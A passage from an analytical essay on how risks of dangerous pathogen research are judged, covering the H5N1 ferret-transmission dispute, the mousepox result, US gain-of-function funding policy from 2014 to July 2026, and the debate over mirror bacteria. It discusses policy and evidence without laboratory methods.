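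Another objection is that an assessor who works from a proposal cannot take full credit for protections that only the finished virus can confirm. Fouchier's team tested whether drugs and vaccines worked against the new virus after making it, so the reassuring results were not available when the team proposed the experiment. For some other bird flu strains that researchers later made transmissible in ferrets, no licensed vaccine existed.

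The two sides also disagreed about what share of infected people would die. Fouchier thought the estimate of 60% was far too high, because doctors never see mild cases. Lipsitch and Inglesby found little evidence that many cases had been missed, though they did not consider the question settled. Fouchier also pointed out that no ferret had died after catching his virus through the air. Only six ferrets had caught it that way, so the result is compatible with a true death rate of up to 46%.

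In April 2015, in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, Fouchier accepted three of the criticisms: his factor of 10 needed further analysis, vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and safety equipment could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus. He did not withdraw his conclusion, and he argued that the same objections applied to research on natural pathogens.

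Fouchier's estimate is the weaker of the two because it depends on large reductions that nobody had measured. The estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby may also be inaccurate, because it describes an average laboratory working with a virus that spreads well among people, and Fouchier's laboratory and virus may not have matched that description.

### Relying on one number

If a funder had limited the risk of starting a pandemic to one in a million a year, the experiments would have exceeded that limit at least a hundredfold by Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation. Fouchier's calculation puts the risk at less than one 30,000th of the limit. The funder's decision would have depended on who chose the inputs, even though both sides started with the same records.

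Neither side was neutral. Fouchier was defending his own laboratory, and Lipsitch had already argued against the experiments in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014). Lipsitch and Inglesby asked for an assessment directed by people with no personal stake in the result, as Kent had done for colliders.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also pointed out that the calculation itself could be wrong, a problem Ord and colleagues had identified in collider safety reports. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's model was badly mistaken, and the true yearly risk in that case were 1 in 10,000, the possibility of error alone would add a risk of 1 in 10 million a year, over 3,000 times his highest figure. Even a reviewer who accepted each of his inputs as the best available guess would therefore have no reason to believe the total.

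Reviewers would learn more from a table that listed each input, the evidence for it, and which other inputs could fail with it. They could then see that the bird flu dispute was mostly about whether somebody would notice an infection in time, and ask for better evidence on that. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) called for such research in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, after their firm carried out the government's risk-benefit study. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) examined regular testing of laboratory staff, which could find unsuspected infections.

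### What the researchers hoped to gain

Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to identify genetic changes that would help H5N1 spread between mammals. Health officials could then look for those changes in viruses from birds and patients, and respond before a pandemic began. The experiments also answered a question that had divided experts, some of whom doubted before 2011 that H5N1 posed a serious pandemic threat. *Reply to “Can limited scientific value of potential pandemic pathogen experiments justify the risks?”* (Casadevall, Howard and Imperiale, 2014) describes the results as unequivocal evidence that the virus could become able to spread between mammals, and as useful for preparing better drugs, vaccines and surveillance.

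The CDC used the results to judge the threat from another bird flu strain, H7N9, and sent teams to Cambodia after finding some of the changes identified in the experiments in H5N1 viruses there. Fouchier added that natural influenza pandemics had come about every 30 years over the past century, so the next one was far more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory.

Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted that the surveillance worked, since nobody had ever identified a pandemic strain in advance. The same genetic change can have different effects in different viruses. The 2009 pandemic virus lacked one of the changes that specialists considered most worrying, so anyone searching for that change might have dismissed the virus. Several countries were also stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the experiments.

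They also thought that Fouchier could not fully defend both the safety of his virus and its usefulness. He had once called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but later argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people. If only a quarter of such viruses were dangerous to humans, the risk from an accident would fall to a quarter, but three out of four warnings based on these experiments would direct health officials to the wrong virus. Fouchier had already argued that virologists can learn general principles from ferrets, as immunologists do from mice, provided that they check the results before applying them to people. This argument is a good defence of the experiments as basic research, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they would soon help to predict pandemics.

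A fair assessment compares the experiments with other uses of the same money and staff. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted reviewers to ask what the experiments would add to a programme of vaccine development, surveillance and safer laboratory work. Casadevall and his co-authors objected that funding is not a fixed sum, because public fear of pandemics might bring in extra money for all of this work. Even with extra money, reviewers would still need to choose the safer of two experiments that answer the same question. The proof that an H5N1 virus could spread between mammals was probably the only finding that had no safer substitute. Its value depends on whether it changed anyone's plans, and Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no sign that it had.

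### Mousepox and the unexpected result

The bird flu proposals should have been easy cases for early review, because the work was meant to increase transmissibility. An Australian experiment published in 2001 is a much harder case. Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues were trying to control plagues of mice with a contagious contraceptive. They altered the mousepox virus, a relative of smallpox that does not infect people, hoping it would make female mice infertile. Instead, the virus killed mice of a type that normally survives mousepox, including some the researchers had vaccinated. This raised the fear that someone could make smallpox deadlier in a similar way.

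The result fits two entries on the Fink committee's list, since the virus was more harmful and could overcome a vaccine. But the plan's stated aim was a contraceptive for mice, and a reviewer who compared that aim with the list would probably have approved it. Two other Australian scientists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued later in 2001 that earlier research had made the outcome predictable. A specialist in the immune response to poxviruses might therefore have raised the alarm, but a general biosafety committee could easily have missed it.

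This is the Collingridge dilemma in a single experiment, and a longer list of forbidden aims would not solve it. A funder could require researchers to stop and report as soon as a result matches an item on the list, whatever they had intended. The rule would not prevent them from making the first dangerous virus, but it could prevent further experiments with it. For mousepox, that might have been early enough, because the altered virus posed little danger to people. The greater danger was that someone would apply the method to smallpox, and reviewers could still have considered that before publication.

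## US funding rules for dangerous pathogen research, 2014 to 2026

The conditions that the US health department set in February 2013 covered only experiments expected to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. Over the next 13 years, officials extended early review to other pathogens. In July 2026 they banned federal funding for some experiments.

### The 2014 pause and the Gryphon study

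On 17 October 2014, after the accidents at the CDC that summer, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause covered work that scientists could reasonably expect to make these viruses more harmful or better at spreading through the air between mammals. The White House also asked researchers already doing such work to stop. NIH halted 21 projects and later let 10 continue, including efforts to adapt the MERS virus to mice so that researchers could test treatments.

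During the pause, NIH paid Gryphon Scientific, the consulting firm where Ritterson and Casagrande worked, to study the risks and benefits. In the final report, published in 2016, the firm's analysts divided the risk of an accident into three parts: how often a virus would escape a laboratory, how likely the first infections were to grow into an uncontrollable outbreak, and how many people the outbreak would harm. They modelled all three for a natural strain, then modelled them again after changing a trait such as transmissibility, and compared the results.

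They relied mainly on comparing the altered strain with the natural one because they had too little data on human error in laboratories to trust an absolute figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one infected worker has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic with the natural strain and a 10% chance with the altered one. The alteration makes a pandemic ten times more likely, however often workers become infected. The comparison therefore avoids part of the dispute between Fouchier and his critics, who could not agree on the rate of infections. But a funder cannot use it to judge whether either risk is acceptable.

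Gryphon found that the added risk varied greatly between experiments. Greater transmissibility added the most risk in viruses that did not already spread well among people, such as bird flu and some coronaviruses. The analysts assessed the benefits qualitatively, by interviewing specialists and looking for other ways to get the same results. Some of the clearest benefits came from work that few people objected to, such as making vaccine viruses grow faster.

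In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) complains that the government commissioned Gryphon's report only after the controversy had erupted, and that nobody ever weighed the risks against the benefits. He is right about the timing, since the bird flu experiments were over by 2011, but only partly right about the weighing. Gryphon left that task to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which concluded in May 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. The board had no common measure for comparing a possible pandemic with a possible scientific advance, so its conclusion was a matter of judgement.

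### The 2017 framework

In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause, and proposals to make viruses more dangerous then faced an extra review before the final funding decision (The Verge, *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding*, 2017). The new framework covered *enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, which are pathogens that have been made more transmissible or more virulent and would probably both spread widely among people and make them seriously ill.

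A proposal first went through ordinary scientific review. If it did well, staff at the funding agency decided whether the researchers could "reasonably" be expected to create, transfer or use such a pathogen. If so, they sent the proposal to a group in the health department, which asked, among other things, whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the benefits justified the risks. The group advised the agency, which made the funding decision.

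By 2022 this group had reviewed only three projects. Two of them continued the bird flu research of Kawaoka and Fouchier, and the department approved both. Few scientists may have proposed dangerous work, or agency staff may have seldom recognised it, because the group saw only the proposals that staff sent. Outsiders could not tell which, since the department did not publish the reviewers' names or much about their reasoning.

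The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the framework in January 2023. It found that the health department had never set a standard for what researchers could "reasonably" expect, so officials could interpret the same proposal differently. It recommended that the department write such a standard and tell the public more about its reviews.

### The 2024 policy and Executive Order 14292

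The White House replaced the framework in May 2024, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic and concern about US-funded research on bat viruses in Wuhan, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The new policy widened the range of research that needed special review, though less than officials had proposed a year earlier. It had one category for dual-use research of concern and another for work that might produce a more dangerous pandemic pathogen.

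The important change was that, under NIH's rules for carrying out the policy, researchers had to make the first assessment of whether their work fell into either category. Their institutions needed a committee to review it. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that a scientist who broke the rules could lose federal funding, and that the whole institution might lose its support for life science research. They also identified a weakness in the existing rules, which applied only to federally funded research.

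The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a new policy within 120 days, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* describes bills in Congress that had proposed either an independent federal review or a ban on federal funding.

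NIH stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research two days after the order. In June 2025 NIH announced that it would end support for such research by foreign organisations in "countries of concern" or countries with inadequate oversight. It also said it would suspend support for all other dangerous gain-of-function research at least until a new policy was in force.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a leading critic of this research, called the order a "major step", according to Reason (2025). Marc Lipsitch supported it more cautiously. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several other experts thought the order was worded so broadly that it might stop low-risk studies with high potential benefits.

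In July 2025 the microbiologists' association ASM wrote to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations, objecting that NIH had suspended dozens of grants, including research "long recognized as essential to public health" (ASM, 2025). Because NIH had already reviewed these projects and agreed to fund them, laboratories lost work and money that an earlier decision would have saved. The replacement policy, due in early September 2025, arrived more than ten months late.

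### The policy of July 2026

The White House approved the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July 2026 and released it on 28 July. It replaces the 2024 policy and three older ones. In the text that ASPR has published, research is dangerous if it could do serious harm to society and leads to at least one of seven outcomes:

- The agent becomes more harmful. This includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules.
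- It can overcome immunity or a vaccine.
- It resists useful drugs or other treatments, or escapes detection.
- It becomes more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse.
- It infects different species or different tissues.
- People, animals or plants become more susceptible to it.
- Researchers create or recreate an agent that had been eradicated or had died out.

Under this policy, serious harm could be a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals or a heavy loss to agriculture. The policy covers any microbe or toxin, while earlier rules on dual-use research applied to lists of named agents. Its categories depend on how likely an outcome is.

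| Category | Likelihood of a listed outcome | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Researchers seek or achieve it, or run a substantial risk of it | Banned |
| Potentially dangerous | It could potentially result | Allowed if an independent review finds that the work is not in the banned category |
| Neither | Absent, or highly unlikely | Allowed, subject to possible audit |

For most proposals the process has seven steps.

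1. Before applying, the lead researcher compares the plan with the definitions and attests to the result in writing. An official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate.
2. If the work may be dangerous or potentially dangerous, the researcher and an institutional committee write an initial risk-benefit analysis before they submit the proposal. The committee needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest.
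3. If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, they write a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan must include any changes to the experiment that are needed to keep it out of the banned category.
4. A single federal review body studies these documents and sends the agency a recommendation, normally within 90 days. In an emergency, or when national security requires it, officials can ask for an answer within 30 days.
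5. The agency decides. If it pays for the work, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the researchers are following the plan.
6. If the research may at any time meet the definition of dangerous, the researchers must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.
7. Each year the review body may audit up to 25% of the attestations in which researchers declared that their work was not potentially dangerous.

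A researcher or institution that breaks these rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

The policy combines both kinds of early decision, a limit and an assessment. The ban can influence scientists before they design an experiment. The review comes later, but its third step still allows researchers to change the design, as Rozell recommends. The limit has no number, so one reviewer could take "substantial risk" to mean 5% and another 50%.

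The rules also partly meet Kent's request for assessors without a stake in the outcome. Members of the review body must have no conflicts of interest, but the agencies that fund the research set up the body and do not have to follow its recommendations.

Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a person, institution or country "of concern". A scientist may therefore use federal money to design a dangerous virus on a computer, and the rules apply once a proposal includes making it. The exemption makes sense for preventing accidents, since a file cannot infect anyone, but less sense for preventing misuse, because a design could help someone else make the virus.

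The ban also applies only to federally funded research. Institutions that receive federal life science funds must check all their research against the definitions and report any privately funded work in the two riskier categories every year. Companies and institutes without federal funds are only encouraged to follow similar procedures. According to a footnote, stopping this research everywhere in the United States would require a new law.

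### One proposal under the new rules

A hypothetical university team wants to know whether a cattle virus could become resistant to a new antiviral drug. The virus sometimes infects farm workers but seldom spreads between people. If resistance appears easily, doctors and vets should not rely on the drug alone.

The team is looking for resistance, which is on the list, so whether the ban applies depends on whether a resistant virus could do serious harm to society. Scientists could honestly disagree about that, since one might judge that the virus spreads too poorly among people to matter, while another might point out that it spreads well among cattle and that agricultural losses count under the policy. According to a footnote, officials should weigh any contribution to new treatments against the harm, but it does not explain how.

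The lead researcher attests that the work is potentially dangerous. She and the institution's committee write the initial analysis, and the agency likes the proposal enough to ask for a full assessment. While writing the assessment, the committee notices that the team could answer most of the research question with a weakened vaccine strain. The team changes its plan, and the review body recommends funding 80 days later. The review takes a few months and removes much of the hazard.

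In the second year, a technician finds that one resistant variant grows far better in human cells than the strain they started with. Nobody intended or predicted this. The team has to stop at once, tell the committee and the agency within a day, and wait for a decision. If the team had originally attested that the work was harmless, the same duty would apply, but no outside reviewer would have examined the plan, and the team might still be using the original virus.

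### Classifying an experiment by a result nobody has seen

To choose the right category, researchers and reviewers have to predict what an experiment will produce. The line between banned and reviewable work depends on the difference between a "substantial risk" and a "non-trivial likelihood", the policy's definition of potential. Experts who agree about the biology could still disagree about which phrase describes it. The Government Accountability Office found the same fault in the 2017 framework, although the new text at least attempts a definition.

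Another difficulty is that the policy exempts outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely, even if they would be catastrophic. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a pandemic strain, that the strain would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping and spreading, and that it would then kill 10 million people. Multiplying the three numbers gives one expected death, yet most experts would call producing the strain highly unlikely and exempt the project.

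The first prediction of a project's danger also comes from the researcher, who has the most to lose if it is unfavourable. Wain-Hobson (2026) defends this arrangement, arguing that researchers know their science better than any official. He has a point about their knowledge, but a scientist who declares a project potentially dangerous faces months of extra work and a possible refusal. Declaring it harmless avoids both unless an auditor disagrees.

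The audits are a weak check on researchers' own assessments. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposals would produce a dangerous organism and that researchers flag 7 of them. Even if auditors examined the maximum 25% of the other attestations at random, they would on average pick fewer than one of the three missed proposals, with a 42% chance of picking none. They would then have to recognise the danger from the same documents in which the researcher had missed it.

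Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, has compared the policy with Fermi's caution before the first nuclear reactor. In a newspaper article that Wain-Hobson quotes, Bhattacharya wrote that Fermi went ahead only after calculating that the chance of blowing up Chicago was zero. The comparison makes biology seem more predictable than it is. Fermi's team could measure the neutrons as the reactor grew and slow the reaction with control rods. Virologists have no reliable way to calculate from a virus's genes how well it will spread among people, and the policy does not require them to estimate a probability.

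### What the duty to halt can and cannot do

The duty to halt partly solves the problem of predicting results, because it depends on what researchers find rather than what they intended. It would have applied to the mousepox work as soon as vaccinated mice began to die. Stopping at that point keeps researchers from repeating the experiment, altering the virus further or shipping it to other laboratories.

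But the first dangerous organism may already have infected someone by the time its properties become clear. The policy also does not require researchers to destroy what they have made, so unless an agency adds that requirement, the organism can stay in a freezer while officials decide what to do. The researchers will also still know how to make it.

The rule also works only if somebody recognises the result. Researchers would probably notice if their mice died, but a change that helps a virus spread among people may have no visible effect in a dish of cells. The obvious way to find out is to test transmission in animals, but that test might itself need review, which gives a researcher with an odd result a reason not to investigate it.

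NIH has tried a similar rule before. In 2016 it allowed EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation in New York, to continue supporting work in Wuhan on altered bat coronaviruses, provided the work stopped if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In October 2021 NIH told members of Congress that mice infected with one altered virus had become sicker than those infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. NIH added that these viruses were too distantly related to the one behind COVID-19 to have caused the pandemic. EcoHealth replied that it had described the result in a 2018 progress report. Either the researchers did not follow the rule or NIH did not notice their report.

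The 2026 policy sets a clearer deadline and larger penalties, but it can punish researchers for failing to recognise an unexpected danger as well as for hiding one. The threat of punishment should make careful laboratories watch their results more closely. It may also discourage someone who realises a month late what an old result meant from reporting it, because doing so would mean admitting a violation. Aviation regulators often protect pilots who promptly report their own mistakes, and the agencies could offer similar protection in their guidance.

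### Microbiologists and supporters of a ban

ASM (2026) supports oversight but objects to the policy's broad definitions, high penalties and unclear line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research. It warns that a ban on "swaths of research" would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, asked in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) what gap another oversight committee would fill.

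The record since 2014 suggests an answer to Doran. Safer laboratories reduce the chance that a virus escapes, but someone still has to decide whether it should be made, and the only federal group with that task had reviewed three projects in about five years. ASM's objection to the definitions is stronger. NIH suspended dozens of grants under a similar list of outcomes, which shows that the wording can affect many projects, though not how many of those projects were safe.

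Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy as a ban on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. He dismisses ASM's complaint about breadth as "Nonsense", because most of the seven outcomes already appeared in the Fink report of 2004. But the Fink committee's list only triggered a review. Using the same words to define a ban is riskier, because reviewers no longer consider the benefits of a project that a loose definition covers.

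Scientists who favour stricter control do not all share his confidence. Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. Wain-Hobson replies that NIH has no motive to do that. Neither can prove what officials intended. But vague rules can discourage harmless research whatever their purpose, because a cautious university will avoid anything that might cost it five years of funding.

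### Two deadlines for guidance

Much therefore depends on the guidance that agencies write. Accounts of when it is due differ because the policy sets two deadlines. Section 1 gives agencies 180 days to write guidance for their own programmes, and section 4 gives them 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions. Both NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) and Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, mention only the shorter one. Counted from 20 July, the main dates are:

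| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 (90 days) | The federal review body |
| 17 November 2026 (120 days) | Guidance to research institutions, and a list of foreign entities of concern |
| 16 January 2027 (180 days) | Agencies' guidance for their own programmes, new terms for grants, and the institutions' committees |

The difference matters to researchers whose work NIH has suspended, because the suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review mechanisms exist. It could last into January 2027 even if every agency meets its deadlines. On 3 September 2026 NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed the flagged projects as paused, pending requirements that NIH had yet to write. A team that had to stop in June 2025 could therefore wait 19 months before anyone begins to assess its experiment under the new rules.

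## Mirror life: a risk assessed before anyone can create it

The US funding ban of July 2026 also covers mirror organisms, which nobody has yet made. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, but life almost always uses only one. DNA and RNA are made of right-handed building blocks, and proteins of left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would have the opposite form.

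Chemists have made individual mirror molecules for decades. Some are promising as drugs, because the body's enzymes fit natural molecules and break down mirror ones slowly. Unlike a mirror drug, a mirror bacterium could multiply. It would have to come from a laboratory, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all of a cell's molecules at once.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* alongside a 299-page technical report, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues (2024) argued that nobody should create mirror life. They thought the ability to do so was probably at least ten years away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. According to the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), experts convened by the British government thought this ability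 was "at least decades away" but did not rule out a sudden breakthrough.

### How a mirror bacterium might escape its enemies

Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut or lungs, and the immune system normally destroys them. Adamala and colleagues feared that it might fail to destroy a mirror bacterium, for three reasons:

1. Immune cells recognise bacteria with receptors that fit particular molecules on the invader. The mirror versions might not fit, so the cells might not react.
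2. To make antibodies against an unfamiliar protein, the body usually has to cut the protein up and display the pieces. Mirror proteins resist cutting.
3. The bacterium could feed on nutrients that have no handedness, which are present inside animals and plants. It could then multiply until it killed its host.

A mirror bacterium might not need the adaptations that most germs need to infect a particular species, so a single strain could threaten people, animals and plants.

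A mirror bacterium might also face few natural threats outside the body. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it, and most natural antibiotics might not affect it. It could then spread like an invasive species, repeatedly exposing people, animals and plants to infection. Mirror antibiotics might help some patients, but treating whole forests and oceans with them would be impossible.

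At Asilomar, biologists had relied on weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues considered and rejected the same solution. A mirror bacterium that depended on an artificial nutrient might evolve to do without it, or a technician might make a mistake. Someone could also remove the safeguard deliberately, which the researchers expected to be fairly easy once the organism existed.

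### Assessing an organism that nobody has designed

Researchers could assess a mirror bacterium without a design because it would be the mirror image of an ordinary one. If its only nutrients were mirror-image or had no handedness, it would behave exactly like its natural counterpart. The common gut bacterium *E. coli* grows well without handed nutrients, so a mirror *E. coli* should too.

Researchers can study, one molecule at a time, how mirror life would interact with ordinary life, for example by exposing immune cells to a mirror protein. They can also test a mirror-image antibiotic on an ordinary bacterium, which should respond exactly as a mirror bacterium would to the ordinary antibiotic. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* reports that, in computer simulations, antibiotics bind less strongly to the mirror versions of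 their targets.

The evidence becomes weaker as the claims become larger.

| Claim | Evidence | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| A mirror bacterium could grow | *E. coli* grows without handed nutrients | How well it would compete with natural microbes for food |
| Antibodies might fail | In experiments, mirror proteins resisted cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies | How a whole animal would respond to a living mirror cell |
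| Natural enemies might fail | Viruses and predators depend on molecules that fit their prey | Whether some predators could still eat it, or adapt |
| It could spread worldwide | Invasive species with few predators have spread widely | How fast and how far it would go |

The technical report on mirror bacteria identifies possible hazards but gives no probability of a catastrophe. Michael Kay, a biochemist and co-author, said that "we don't have enough information to make a definitive estimate", according to IFLScience. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* points out that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the report. The researchers also could not derive a bound on the risk from nature, as physicists did for RHIC, because nobody knows of any mirror bacterium that has ever lived on Earth.

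The British experts observed, "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being." This is an extreme form of the Collingridge dilemma, because researchers would have to create the hazard to get the missing evidence. But they can study some open questions without creating mirror life, such as how animals respond to mirror proteins, which cannot reproduce.

### From a goal to a warning

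The idea that mirror life might be dangerous was more than 30 years old. In *Opening remarks*, a presentation to a US National Academies workshop, Smith (2025) quotes a 1992 letter in *Science* which warned that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life and advised its makers to consider the matter "in detail before getting started". Nobody followed this advice for decades. The geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis were enthusiastic about mirror life in their book *Regenesis*. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, they expected it to be self-contained because it would not interact with other life. The later warning is based on the same lack of interaction, because a microbe that other organisms cannot attack is hard to stop.

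In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, totalling nearly $4 million, to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Public funding began before anyone had thoroughly assessed the risk. By the end of 2024, however, nobody had designed a complete mirror cell, and no large facility depended on the work.

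Several people who had hoped to create mirror life, including Church and Kay, signed the warning. So did some recipients of the 2019 funding, according to Asimov Press. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, stopped her own research on mirror cells, ZME Science reports. Most of the authors at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk. They had less reason than most people to exaggerate the danger, because the warning went against their own plans, though their change of mind does not prove them right.

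### Scientists who think the danger is overstated

According to slides from the workshop, published by the National Academies, a mirror germ would probably not be good at causing disease, because many germs do so with molecules that fit those of their host, and the mirror versions would not fit. The most likely exceptions are mirror versions of certain hospital bacteria that form slimy films, because handedness matters little in forming them. Even these would have to compete with natural microbes, and it is unclear whether a few mirror hospital infections would amount to a global catastrophe.

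Some immune defences might also still work. The body makes small proteins whose electric charge lets them kill bacteria of either handedness. *Microbial Primer* accepts this, but points out that nobody knows how the body would switch on these defences if it had not detected the infection. Antibodies might also help. A document from the workshop cites at least one study suggesting that some antibodies prefer right-handed amino acids, so the body might learn to recognise a mirror bacterium. According to the National Academies, nobody has tested this experimentally.

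Those who issued the warning can reply that a mirror bacterium would not need any special means of attack to cause harm if nothing stopped it from growing. The British experts compared such a bacterium to a cancer that takes up oxygen, nutrients and space, and thought that even a little growth could be harmful. They also said that nobody knows whether its ability to evade the immune system would outweigh its reduced ability to cause disease. The critics have therefore shown that the worst case is uncertain, but they have not ruled it out.

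The case for creating mirror bacteria despite this uncertainty is weak because the expected benefits are small. The bacteria might be used to make mirror drugs, but WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) argues that better chemical methods could produce enough. The British experts were less optimistic, noting that chemists cannot yet make some promising mirror molecules on a large scale. A delay could therefore keep some useful drugs from patients, though mirror bacteria are no closer than chemical methods to producing them.

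Mirror life comes close to meeting Gardiner's conditions for precaution. Nobody has reliable probabilities, little would be lost by not creating it, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. Scientists mainly dispute whether it meets his further requirement that the threat be realistic. The usual objection to strong precaution, that it forbids every option, has little force here because going without mirror bacteria is not known to endanger anyone.

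### Where to draw the line

John Glass, one of the authors, told *Nature* in 2025 that nearly everyone agreed that creating mirror life was "a very, very bad idea" (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Scientists agree much less about which earlier steps to forbid.

The main dispute concerns the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. Chemists now have to make mirror proteins by joining short pieces, but a mirror ribosome could assemble whole ones. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, is trying to build one. In a comment in *Nature*, Zhu (2025) points out that dozens of research groups, including some at drug companies, have studied mirror molecules over the past three decades. He expects a mirror ribosome to speed up drug discovery considerably. According to the blog post *Mirror Life*, he compares stopping now to banning alternating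 current before electrification.

*Smithsonian Magazine* quotes Zhu's warning that some mirror molecules could be toxic, or so useful that they become pollutants. Adamala told *Nature* that pursuing mirror life was not worth the risk.

At the workshop, the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Scientists who had one might develop a self-copying mixture of molecules and then enclose it in a membrane. Another participant, Joel Schneider, thought serious technical obstacles might remain between a ribosome and a living cell.

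A mirror ribosome in a test tube might make the drugs that people would otherwise want mirror bacteria to produce. It would then be the kind of safer substitute Rozell recommends, but building it would also bring scientists closer to creating mirror bacteria.

The main proposals differ in how early they would stop research:

- Adamala and colleagues would forbid work that aims to create a mirror organism, and prevent anyone from making a full mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins. They also suggested monitoring purchases of some mirror building blocks. They wanted no new limits on other research into mirror molecules.
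- The British experts suggested a maximum length for mirror DNA. This would allow short strands for drugs, but could interfere with research on storing data in long ones.
- James Smith, who works for the nonprofit Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, wants clear technical milestones at which research stops while people weigh the evidence.
- Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* argues that such pauses are not enough. If legitimate laboratories solve most of the technical problems, malicious people might manage the rest. Governments should therefore stop research much earlier, even at the price of some useful discoveries.

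The earlier limits protect better against misuse, but they also restrict research that is probably harmless in itself. The choice depends largely on how hard it would be to get from a mirror ribosome to a living mirror cell, which the workshop did not settle.

Alta Charo, a legal scholar who spoke at the workshop, drew two warnings from earlier disputes. Some bans on human cloning in the 1990s defined it so badly that they also covered ordinary laboratory work. She also warned that a moratorium without criteria for ending it is effectively a prohibition. Adamala and colleagues say they would reconsider if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. But if much of that evidence requires a living mirror organism, nobody can meet this condition safely. Even a permanent ban on mirror bacteria would sacrifice few benefits. Much more could be lost by permanently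 banning mirror ribosomes, so that ban needs stronger evidence and a condition for lifting it that researchers can meet.

### Meetings and official action since 2024

The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports plans for meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore on the future of mirror life research. The Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (kz24.news) reports an international conference in Singapore on 28 September 2026.

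The National Academies held their workshop in Washington on 29 and 30 September 2025. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund had requested it, and 11 of the *Science* article's co-authors sit on the fund's advisory committee. But the programme included sceptics, and participants reported that significant evidence was missing. One said it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk. The workshop was not designed to reach a consensus, so its published proceedings do not represent the Academies' own view.

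International bodies have mostly issued advice. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms, according to Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*, but Charo observed that nobody could enforce it. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to define red lines well before mirror life becomes feasible. Several charitable funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create it. The American ban has more force but covers only federally funded research.

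Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND, argue that governments cannot wait for events before acting, because there may be few early warning signs and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to work openly with other scientific powers, especially China, and to promise not to create mirror life even if it suspects another country of trying. Secret research on defences could look like a weapons programme and start the race that the policy is meant to prevent.

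### Whether the warning depended on how little was at stake

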